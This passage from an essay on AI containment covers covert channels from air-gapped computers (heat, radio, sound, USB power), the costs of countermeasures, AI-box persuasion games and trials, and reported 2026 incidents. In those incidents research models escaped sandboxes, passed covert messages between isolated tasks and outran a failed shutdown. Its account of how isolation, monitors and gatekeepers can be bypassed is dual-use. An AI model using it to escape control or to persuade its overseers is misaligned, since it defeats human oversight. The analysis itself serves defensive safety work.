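An air-gapped computer still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. *BitWhisper* (Guri et al., 2015) reports an experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel in which two desktop computers placed close together used heat to exchange 1 to 8 bits an hour. Beyond 40 centimetres, the receiving computer detected nothing.

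Radio leaks data much faster. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) measured 1,000 bits per second at up to 3 metres, with 2% to 4% of bits wrong. At 100 bits per second, the signal reached 7 metres without errors. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) tested leakage via the power that a computer supplies through its USB ports and measured 0.2 to 1 bit per second.

The table adds results for other media. The figures for magnetic fields and mains electricity come from Choi and colleagues' comparison of earlier work. The figure for sound is from *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of offline cryptocurrency wallets, and the figure for light is from Guri's survey *Mind The Gap* (2024).

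| Medium | Reported rate | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | Up to 40 cm | Another computer |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit per second | Plugged in or within sight | Phone, person or camera |
| Magnetic fields | Up to 5 bits per second | Close to the computer | Smartphone |
| Sound | 20 bits per second | 19 m | Computer with a microphone |
| Mains electricity | 10–1,000 bits per second | Along the wiring | Current sensor |
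| Light | Hundreds of bits per second | Line of sight | Optical sensor |
| Radio | 1,000 bits per second | 3 m | Radio receiver |

Particular teams achieved these rates with particular equipment, and many of the rates come from one laboratory. Each rate is a lower bound on what the channel can carry under the conditions of the test. Unlike Shannon's capacity, it is not an upper limit, so a cleverer sender might do better. Conditions in an ordinary office might also be worse for the sender than those in the test.

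#### What the experiments assume

In all these experiments, the sending computer already runs the attacker's software. This is hard for a human attacker to arrange, but a boxed AI is itself the untrusted software on the computer. It may still lack some of the access the experiments used. For example, Choi and colleagues' method needs administrator rights, which a sandbox would normally deny. But the heat experiment also worked from inside a virtual machine, a common kind of sandbox.

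The receiving end is a greater obstacle. In the heat experiment, the second computer also ran the attacker's software. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a smartwatch to pick up sound, which requires the attacker to take over both the computer and the watch of someone sitting near it. Other methods need a radio receiver, a sensor on the wiring or a person who watches a device. An AI with no outside accomplice has to gain control of a suitable receiver before it can use any of these channels, and the air gap makes that hard.

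Signals can also travel inwards, which matters for input boxing. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) describes how an isolated device with no radio hardware can receive radio commands through walls. The device again has to be running the attacker's code already, and somebody outside has to transmit the commands. Keepers therefore cannot be certain that nothing reaches the AI, even if they remove every microphone, camera and antenna.

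Attackers who have breached real air-gapped networks used much simpler methods. According to Guri's survey, the best-known cases, including the Stuxnet attack on industrial control systems, began with infected USB drives. After one such case in 2008, the US Department of Defense banned removable flash drives from its computers. USB drives are also far better for carrying data out, since one drive can hold what the radio channel would take centuries to transmit.

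### Large secrets and small ones

At 8 bits an hour, a 128-bit encryption key takes 16 hours to leak. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a terabyte of model weights (another name for parameters) would take a trillion hours, or about 114 million years. The next table compares them at other rates.

| Rate | 128-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour | 16 hours | 114 million years |
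| 0.1 bits per second | 21 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.13 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 billion bits per second (a fast network) | Almost instant | 2.2 hours |

At any given rate, leaking the weights takes 62.5 billion times as long as leaking the key. A rate limit that delays the theft of the weights by a century lets the key out in a twentieth of a second. Rate limits can therefore protect large secrets very well while hardly protecting small ones. The heat channel leaks far more slowly than the rate at which the 1985 guideline recommended keeping records, but it could still leak Gligor's 64-bit key in eight hours, which is exactly how long the key stays in use.

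An attacker can somewhat reduce the time needed to leak a model's weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the weights to a quarter of their size, but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Using a thousand channels in parallel would cut the time to a thousandth. With both changes, the leak would still take about 28,000 years at 8 bits an hour per channel, but only about three weeks at 1,000 bits per second per channel.

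#### Limits on outbound data at AI developers

At least one AI developer uses the size of its weights in this way. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and did not publish the limit. It expected eventually to make the limit low enough that an attacker who had broken into a large part of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed.

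These limits are much looser than the covert-channel thresholds, because the same environments have to send answers to users. A million answers of 1,000 characters is about a gigabyte. If a service sent that much each day and an attacker could replace all of it with weights, stealing a terabyte would take almost three years. But a service that sends a billion such answers a day sends out a terabyte in that time. A cap on the total would then give little protection, so the developer also has to limit individual machines or recognise traffic that isn't answers.

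Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop human thieves outside governments, but the controls would also slow an AI that tried to copy itself elsewhere. They would not stop an AI from sending a password, a short program or a persuasive message, because each of these fits in one ordinary answer.

### Noam Brown's warning

In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed air-gapping computers to contain AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and said, "I'm not convinced that would be sufficient." He described the heat experiment, in which two isolated computers communicate through changes in temperature, and called this research mostly academic. He argued more broadly that people had underestimated AI and should not rely on a single safeguard.

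In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, Dellinger (2026) replied that nearer threats deserve attention first. He traced the remark to the 2015 experiment and pointed to its low data rate, short range and need for malware on the computers, but accepted that current AI models might improve on the old techniques. He also noted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the written reasoning of models that had recently broken out of containment and hacked other organisations. Brown had said such monitoring would have stopped them immediately.

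Dellinger is right about priorities, since an available safeguard that is switched off is a more urgent problem than a leak of 8 bits an hour. However, his point about malware is weaker if both computers run AI models that would cooperate, because neither computer would need to infect the other. The models could agree on a plan in a few days, using messages of a few dozen bytes. If both computers are air-gapped, though, the heat channel only connects them to each other, and the AIs still need a way out of at least one of them.

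### What countermeasures cost

The simplest countermeasure is distance. Moving two computers a metre apart defeats the heat channel as measured in 2015, but the radio signals in the table travelled 3 metres and the sound signals 19 metres. *BeatCoin* describes a zone around the protected computer where phones, cameras and other computers are banned. This is feasible for a laboratory with guards, though everyone who works there has to leave their phone and watch outside. It is impractical in most homes and offices.

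Metal shielding weakens radio signals but never reduces the amount of data they can carry to exactly zero. Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through it, and shielded rooms cost money to build and maintain. Keepers can also remove components such as speakers, but the computer then cannot play sound, and Guri's survey describes ways around this measure. Monitoring for suspicious signals produces many false alarms because other computers and screens give off similar ones. Leak-detection software fails if the program it monitors has enough privileges to bypass it.

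Noise can drown out a signal. A jamming transmitter does this for radio or sound, and an operating system can do it for timing by making its clocks slightly random. Gligor cites a test in which such "fuzzy time" slowed a computer by only 5% to 6%. He also cites an analysis in which extra programs, running only to create interference, removed up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity. With a 75% reduction, an attacker would need four times as long to leak the same data, which is not much protection for a short key.

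Stronger noise can disrupt legitimate work as much as it disrupts the leak. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which all 15 users have to approve each change, so that one user can signal to another by approving or refusing. The system can hide the signal by making each user refuse at random with some probability:

| Chance of a random refusal | Leak per attempt | Average attempts per legitimate change |
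|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

At 20%, the leak falls to about a thirty-fourth of its original rate, but ordinary work takes 28 times as many attempts.

Christiano's filter always reports after exactly ten minutes. Fixed timing like this removes the information that the timing of an answer would reveal, rather than hiding it. However, a question the AI could answer in one minute also takes ten, and the AI has to abandon any question that needs longer. Fixed timing also doesn't prevent leaks through other signals, such as heat.

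#### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. Keepers could use a link into the box to give an AI documents without giving it a connection for replies, or a link out of the box to collect its work without giving anyone a way to send it instructions. Unlike a firewall, which depends on software, a one-way link can enforce its direction physically, for example with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other.

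Reliability is difficult because computers normally confirm each message they receive, and without these confirmations the sender cannot detect lost data. In a payroll example from Moskowitz and Kang, the sending system could reset an employee's hours before the receiving system had read them, and never detect the loss. But if the receiving system sends confirmations, it can leak information through their timing.

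Moskowitz and Kang's compromise, the pump, places a buffer between the two systems. The buffer stores each message, sends the confirmation itself and delivers the message when the receiver is ready. It delays each confirmation by a random amount based on how quickly the receiver has recently responded, so the sender slows down when the receiver does. They call the pump "quasi-secure" because some information about the receiver's speed still reaches the sender, but the pump makes it very hard to leak even short messages quickly this way.

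### Protection against channels nobody has found

The main weakness of these countermeasures is that it may not be possible to list every channel, as Lampson suspected. Jamming protects only the frequencies it covers, and a one-way link protects only the cable it replaces. Even masking, which would in principle stop every leak, requires the customer to know which channels to mask.

Distance is somewhat better, because most signals weaken as they spread, including those nobody has thought of, but it does not help against signals that follow a power cable or a beam of light. Frequently erasing the AI's memory also helps with unknown channels. Lampson required confined programs to keep nothing from one run to the next, which stops them from collecting information over a long period and sending it slowly.

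Replacing secrets regularly protects them against any sufficiently slow channel. If keepers change a 128-bit key every hour, a channel of 8 bits an hour reveals at most 8 bits of each key, leaving an attacker at least 2¹²⁰ possibilities to search. Model weights cannot be replaced this way, but their size protects them against slow channels.

The strongest protection for a secret is to keep it out of the computer, since no channel, known or unknown, can leak a random key that the AI has never received. This does not work for anything the AI produces itself, such as a plan or a persuasive message. To keep those inside, the AI's operators also have to make sure that no person or device outside is ready to receive them.

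## Experiments with human gatekeepers and readers

Technical isolation doesn't restrict the person who reads the AI's answers. That person can carry a message out of the building, type it into another computer, spend money on it or release the AI. A text channel to a person therefore gives the AI indirect access to everything that person can do. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on the risks of reading messages from aliens, considers running an alien AI on a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The paper points out that the researchers who talk to the AI would still have feelings and go home after work.

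This objection is more serious if an AI could easily persuade a gatekeeper, a person who reads a boxed AI's messages and could release it. The only direct evidence comes from role-playing games. Controlled trials of AI persuasion are far more rigorous, but they measure outcomes such as political opinions and donations.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested the claim that a determined gatekeeper could always refuse. He played the AI in a private text chat and tried to convince the other player to let him out. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept him in. By his own account, both released him. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

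After the second game, Yudkowsky published rules for future tests:

- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged throughout.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it.
- Apart from the agreed stake, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats.
- A single gatekeeper has sole power over the release and may not consult anyone.
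- If the gatekeeper tests the AI within the story, the AI player decides the results.
- Both players keep the conversation secret unless they agree otherwise, and publish only the outcome.

The secrecy is meant to stop outsiders from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. It also stops them from checking whether the players followed the rules, or whether the argument would work only in a game. One commenter, in *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, guessed at an argument that could win under the rules but saw no way to adapt it to a real AI.

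Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one escape as the AI and one win as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player got nanobots of its own design released into the story's atmosphere. The player thought this would be an escape in real life, but it did not count as one under Yudkowsky's rules.

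Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the games were a random sample, which they were not. He played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people may be more stubborn than average, but they also take arguments about AI unusually seriously. People may also be more likely to write about an interesting game they lost than about two uneventful hours.

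A person plays the AI in these games, which makes them a weaker simulation but makes each escape more impressive. If a person can talk a committed gatekeeper into opening the box, a superintelligence presumably can too. The games are therefore reasonable evidence against the claim that nobody could ever be persuaded, but they provide almost no information about how often a trained gatekeeper with real responsibilities would give in.

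No one seems to have published a game in which a language model plays the AI against a human gatekeeper, although researchers could now run hundreds of these games cheaply. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studied persuasion in a social hierarchy, but only between language models.

### Trials of AI persuasion

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, describes some experiments in which models matched or beat people and others in which they did worse. The models may have succeeded because the human persuaders had little motivation. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid people for succeeding, and the models still did better. People complied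 less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable, but this would not protect a gatekeeper from an AI that stays reliable until a critical decision.

The most demanding comparison is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted about something neutral. AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, shifted them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.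 Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

AI also had an advantage in persuading people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

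Unlike someone guarding an AI, the participants in these trials had no duty to resist. Simply warning people that an AI will try to change their minds may not help much. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people, most of whom talked to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points when participants were warned beforehand, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less. However, the AI was usually right about the conspiracy theories, so participants had good reason to be persuaded, and the results do not show how well a warning protects people against a false argument.

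The AI had much less influence when it had to wait for a subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The main obstacle was lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. A boxed AI has fewer opportunities to argue for its release with a reader who asks only about protein structures than with a gatekeeper who discusses releasing it.

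No trial has involved a superintelligence, and larger models have so far been only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Ten times as much training compute was associated with only 1.6 more points of opinion change, while two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that the persuasiveness of single messages also levels off as models grow. These figures don't suggest that models are close to being irresistible, but they describe small changes of opinion in short conversations with models weaker than today's.

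### Withholding facts about the reader

An input boxer hopes that an AI will have less power over its readers if it knows nothing about them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that seemed to confirm this. In the trial, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance.

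If each of the six facts had eight possible values, together they would hold at most 18 bits, so a limit on the amount of information would hardly keep them out. But the trial does not establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. The correction raised the P value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal facts from 0.04 to 0.07, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

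Larger trials suggest that facts about readers add little to an AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models about participants' existing views and, in some versions, their demographics, which added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to their readers. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. Keepers might therefore gain more by giving an AI false facts about its readers than by giving it none, though an AI that talks to its readers could notice that the facts don't fit them.

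Knowing what a particular reader believes and wants may be much more useful than knowing their age. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about three policy proposals. The persuader knew all nine facts about the proposals, while the target lacked four of them. The persuader had to choose which facts to reveal so that the target would pick a particular proposal. In some games the persuader could see what the target already knew and valued, and in others it had to find out. The table shows how often OpenAI's model o3 succeeded.

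| Target | Knowledge and values shown | Knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A program that strictly follows assigned values | 65% | 6% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% |

Hiding the information protected the program almost completely, because the program responded only to relevant facts and volunteered nothing. It protected people much less. The difference for people playing a role could be due to chance. The result in the last row is based on only 18 games with the information shown and 23 with it hidden, and Moore and colleagues found that its statistical significance depended on which games they excluded. When o3 could not see what role-players knew and valued, it asked them fewer than one question every two games, yet it still won half the time.

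Withholding facts about readers is easy and probably helps a little, but an AI can also learn about readers from what they write. Keepers who want to hide a reader's views therefore have to restrict the reader's replies as well as the AI's files. A stricter form of input boxing would withhold all information about human psychology, as Chalmers's warning about human texts suggests. No experiment seems to have tested this, because every model in these trials had learned from large amounts of human writing.

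### Shorter messages

Much of the AI's advantage over expert debaters came from how much it could write. After the first study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them. They also tested a version of the AI that was limited to roughly the length and speed of a person's writing.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Opinion change in points |
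|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI with limits on length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 14 |

The limits on length and speed cut the AI's text by about 80% but its influence by only about 30%. This left the AI as influential as a very good human debater, which is still far from harmless. Because the researchers applied both limits together, their results don't show how much each contributed.

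Costello and colleagues tested a milder limit, halving the AI's text from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation. This did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, though the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Replacing the conversation with a single message preserved an estimated 79% of the effect. In the trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a single 200-word message moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them by about 9 to 10.

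The content of the text seems to matter more than its length. In both sets of trials by Hackenburg's groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation correlated strongly with its persuasiveness, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, its effect dropped from 10.9 to 3.8 points. An AI that knows little about a subject might therefore be less persuasive on it, which would give filtered training data a second use. Researchers have not yet tested whether filtering makes a model less persuasive.

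All these messages are also very long by the standards of output boxing. Nobody seems to have tested how much an AI can influence people through answers of only a few bits.

### Safeguards for readers

Keepers can also change who reads the answers and what those readers may do. Researchers do not seem to have tested any of the following arrangements against an AI trying to get itself released.

The simplest safeguard is to require several readers to agree. Suppose an AI has a 48% chance of winning over each reader, the share of opponents who changed sides in the 2026 trial. If five readers decide independently and a majority is enough, the AI succeeds 46% of the time, so the extra readers barely help. If all five have to agree, it succeeds 2.5% of the time. Real readers would be less independent, because they see the same argument and may share the same blind spots. Putting them in separate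 rooms and choosing them from different professions would help. A unanimous rule also lets one mistaken reader block a useful answer. Yudkowsky's rules exclude committees, though he suggested trying them in future games.

Adding readers makes the system less safe if any one of them can release the AI alone. If each has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 63%. Keepers can therefore make sure that the people who talk to the AI have no keys, passwords or access to the computer. Those people can still act on its behalf elsewhere. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the chatbot LaMDA in 2022, came to believe that it was sentient, though it probably had no plan to persuade him of anything. He published conversations with it and looked for a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him.

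A compulsory delay would give an argument's effect time to fade, but only if the AI cannot keep talking to the reader during the delay. In the 2025 trials, about 40% of the opinion change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Another AI could watch the conversation, as *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes. It would not tire or become lonely, but it might also be persuadable. *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025) found that language models persuade other language models more effectively with longer messages, much as they do with people.

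Fixed answer formats leave the AI the least room to argue, and the number of permitted answers limits how many outcomes it can choose between. However, an AI that can also talk to the person choosing can still steer the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked one of five books. Under the most effective of five conditions, 61% picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Keepers who give readers a list of options should therefore not include releasing the AI.

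## Isolation of AI training in practice in 2026

AI laboratories began to isolate their most capable models much more strictly in 2026, after research models at several of them got past restrictions on their network access. OpenAI has published the most about its changes, and it paused training twice to make them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

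### What OpenAI built

OpenAI now saves and indexes real web pages in advance, and its models practise searching this copy instead of the live internet. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026) that all reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models works this way. Researchers outside the company had already built a similar test environment, WebArena, which contains working imitations of a shop, a forum and other sites, and checks whether a model has completed its task there.

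Several layers separate the programs a model runs from the outside world:

- A container, which is a restricted area within an operating system, gives each program only the files and tools its task requires.
- The container runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system, so a program that breaks out of the container still does not control the physical server.
- Firewalls and access rules limit the server's connections, even if a model has taken it over.
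- Monitoring software looks for forbidden activity, and researchers can pause the work.

OpenAI says it aims to ensure that no single failure is enough to let a model reach the internet. If three layers of isolation failed independently and each stopped nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand would get through. Real layers are less independent because the same company configures them all and an intelligent attacker looks for a weakness they share.

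OpenAI therefore tested the outer layer separately. It built a copy of its system for the test and gave models full control of a server there, along with source code and configuration documents. A commenter on Hacker News complained that OpenAI had handed the models all the tools and then acted surprised. Another replied that a test should favour the attacker. That is right if the aim is to learn whether the outer layer holds by itself, but such a test gives little evidence of how often a model would get that far without help.

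OpenAI's strongest models now test the isolation continually. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens and found flaws. Some models left their sandboxes, and others exchanged messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, contributed fixes to public software projects and added monitoring for covert messages. OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past the controls, but this claim can cover only known attempts. The company also expects that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses.

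#### Stopping a model in time

Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they had to pause the work. In September, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

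In November, OpenAI described a faster system. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Researchers can also order a halt, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem. If an alarm again took 15 minutes, the model would run for just under 16 minutes, about a tenth as long as in September. Over a channel of 1,000 bits per second, it could leak thousands of encryption keys in that time, but almost none of a large model's weights. Halting the model also cannot recall messages it has already sent or stop programs it has started on somebody else's computer.

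#### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

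A safety case based on Shovelain and Mckernon's proposal would state how many bits an AI can receive and prove that escape requires more. OpenAI's evidence consists mainly of tests, which can reveal a way out but cannot prove that none exists. Outside checks are valuable because OpenAI runs most of these tests itself. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its safeguards.

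Anthropic has taken a similar step. Kitson reports that it recently disabled live web access in its internal evaluations.

### What a stored web keeps out

Turchin's objection that internet access can hardly be "read-only" largely does not apply to a stored copy of the web, because the AI's requests go to a computer that the laboratory controls. Using a stored copy is therefore mostly a form of output boxing.

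Giving an AI a stored copy of the web is weak input boxing because the copy still contains so much information. If it holds 100 million pages of 3,000 characters each, it contains about 300 billion bits, at roughly one bit per character. A large model can already hold trillions of bits from its earlier training. The copy presumably includes a great deal about software, networks and people, though not random passwords or other information created after the copy was made.

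The model also loses feedback from the outside world. It can act on that world only in what control theory calls an open loop. For example, it might prepare a fraudulent email, but it could not see whether anyone had believed it. Inside the sandbox, it still works in a closed loop, because it sees the result of every command and can try again. With unlimited attempts, a model needs little information in advance, like the prisoner at the door with a four-digit code. An automatic halt therefore also helps by limiting how many attempts the model gets once monitoring has noticed one.

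### The scientists' letter and Green's essay

On October 13, 2026, some 400 scientists published an open letter calling for stronger containment. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid the foundations for today's language models. Dozens of Canadian academics signed it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). In the short term, the signatories wanted laboratories to use strong sandboxes, including air gaps, for "high-assurance containment of cyber-capable AI models" (models that are good at hacking).

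For the longer term, the researchers proposed an international body. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would set containment measures and keep a register of significant AI security incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) describes a body with the power to enforce its standards.

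OpenAI built less isolation than the letter calls for. Ten days after the letter was published, OpenAI explained that it could not cut every connection because it needs some to collect performance data, keep logs and verify identities. It therefore uses strong sandboxes without an air gap. Noam Brown doubted that even a real air gap would be sufficient, because faint channels such as heat would remain. An air gap would still remove the fast connections, through which a model can do far more than through the faint ones.

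Matthew Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) appeared two weeks before the letter. Green describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He points out that incidents were continuing and suspects that the known ones may be only a small part of the total.

AI agents in separate sandboxes have left one another instructions that changed what the recipients did. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the personal agents people already use have more ways to do this, because email, chat and shared documents connect them. A message that takes over one agent and makes it pass the message on would be a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer.

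This is a strong argument against judging each sandbox separately. A thousand agents may each have a sandbox that blocks direct access to the others, but if they all read and write the same documents, they can pass information through them. Keepers would have to count the shared documents as an output of every agent that writes to them and an input to every agent that reads them.

### Practical objections to isolation

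Isolation conflicts with what customers pay for, because an air-gapped AI cannot answer email or repair a live website. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic's developers get more done because of it.

Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing with capability and access. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage still rises tenfold.

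However, laboratories can isolate a model during training and connect it later. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, noting that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The only effect on customers of isolation at this stage is a delay. It would not stop Green's worm, which would spread among agents after their release.

#### Slower research

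OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Many training and evaluation jobs had to wait for engineers to move them to stricter environments, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

Isolation has these drawbacks, but weak isolation also led to the two pauses, which together stopped important training for about 25 days. A stored copy of the web may even help some research, because every model gets the same pages and researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. Isolation most hinders work that needs the live internet, such as testing how well a model follows the news.

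#### Configuration errors

Kitson reports that the September incident involved a configuration error. A large laboratory has thousands of settings, and an AI that tries many approaches needs to find only one mistake it can exploit. Extra layers of isolation help if a mistake in one leaves the others intact, and continual testing may find a mistake before the AI does.

An air gap leaves fewer settings to get wrong because there is no outside connection to configure. OpenAI's reasons for keeping connections make a complete air gap difficult but probably not impossible. A one-way link could carry performance data and logs out, and a computer inside the isolated area could verify identities. But people or other programs would still read the logs, and staff would still need a way to bring in new software and data, such as USB drives, which attackers have used to enter air-gapped networks.

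#### Models that only employees use

Keeping a model inside the company does not isolate it, because employees give it work and act on the results. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew access.

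OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged that all the actions they missed were of low severity, and restored limited access.

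OpenAI sees this as evidence for releasing models in stages, and a small group of closely monitored employees did reveal problems before the public could encounter them. But those employees also had access to valuable systems that most customers lack. For containment, internal use is a kind of release and needs safeguards at least as strong as those around a product.

### Engineering faults and physical limits

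The failures of 2026 had mostly ordinary causes. According to Green, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent's unauthorised activity in late May, but the company did not act until early July. It then rebuilt the affected system without fixing a flaw that had been publicly known for weeks. These lapses, along with the configuration error and the failed shutdown in September, suggest that better routine security would have prevented or shortened some of the incidents.

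Standard products are also not strong enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber frequently defeated an ordinary virtual machine. The tester blamed the large "attack surface", meaning the amount of software in which an attacker might find a flaw. Even harmless features enlarge it, so a box for an AI should have as few features as possible.

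OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that OpenAI reduced safeguards during some evaluations to measure the models' full hacking ability. Those cases are therefore better evidence of how strong the boxes are than of how often a released model would try to leave one.

None of this tests the claim that any AI, however intelligent, can be contained by limiting its information enough. The models knew a great deal about computers, received detailed feedback from their surroundings and worked on systems with network connections. Shovelain and Mckernon's theory would predict the models' success, but so would nearly every other theory. The messages between isolated tasks come closer to testing the claim, because AI models sent them through channels that nobody intended. But Huxiu reports that researchers had usually given the models hints in these cases. A successful message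 also shows that a channel exists without showing how much information it could carry.

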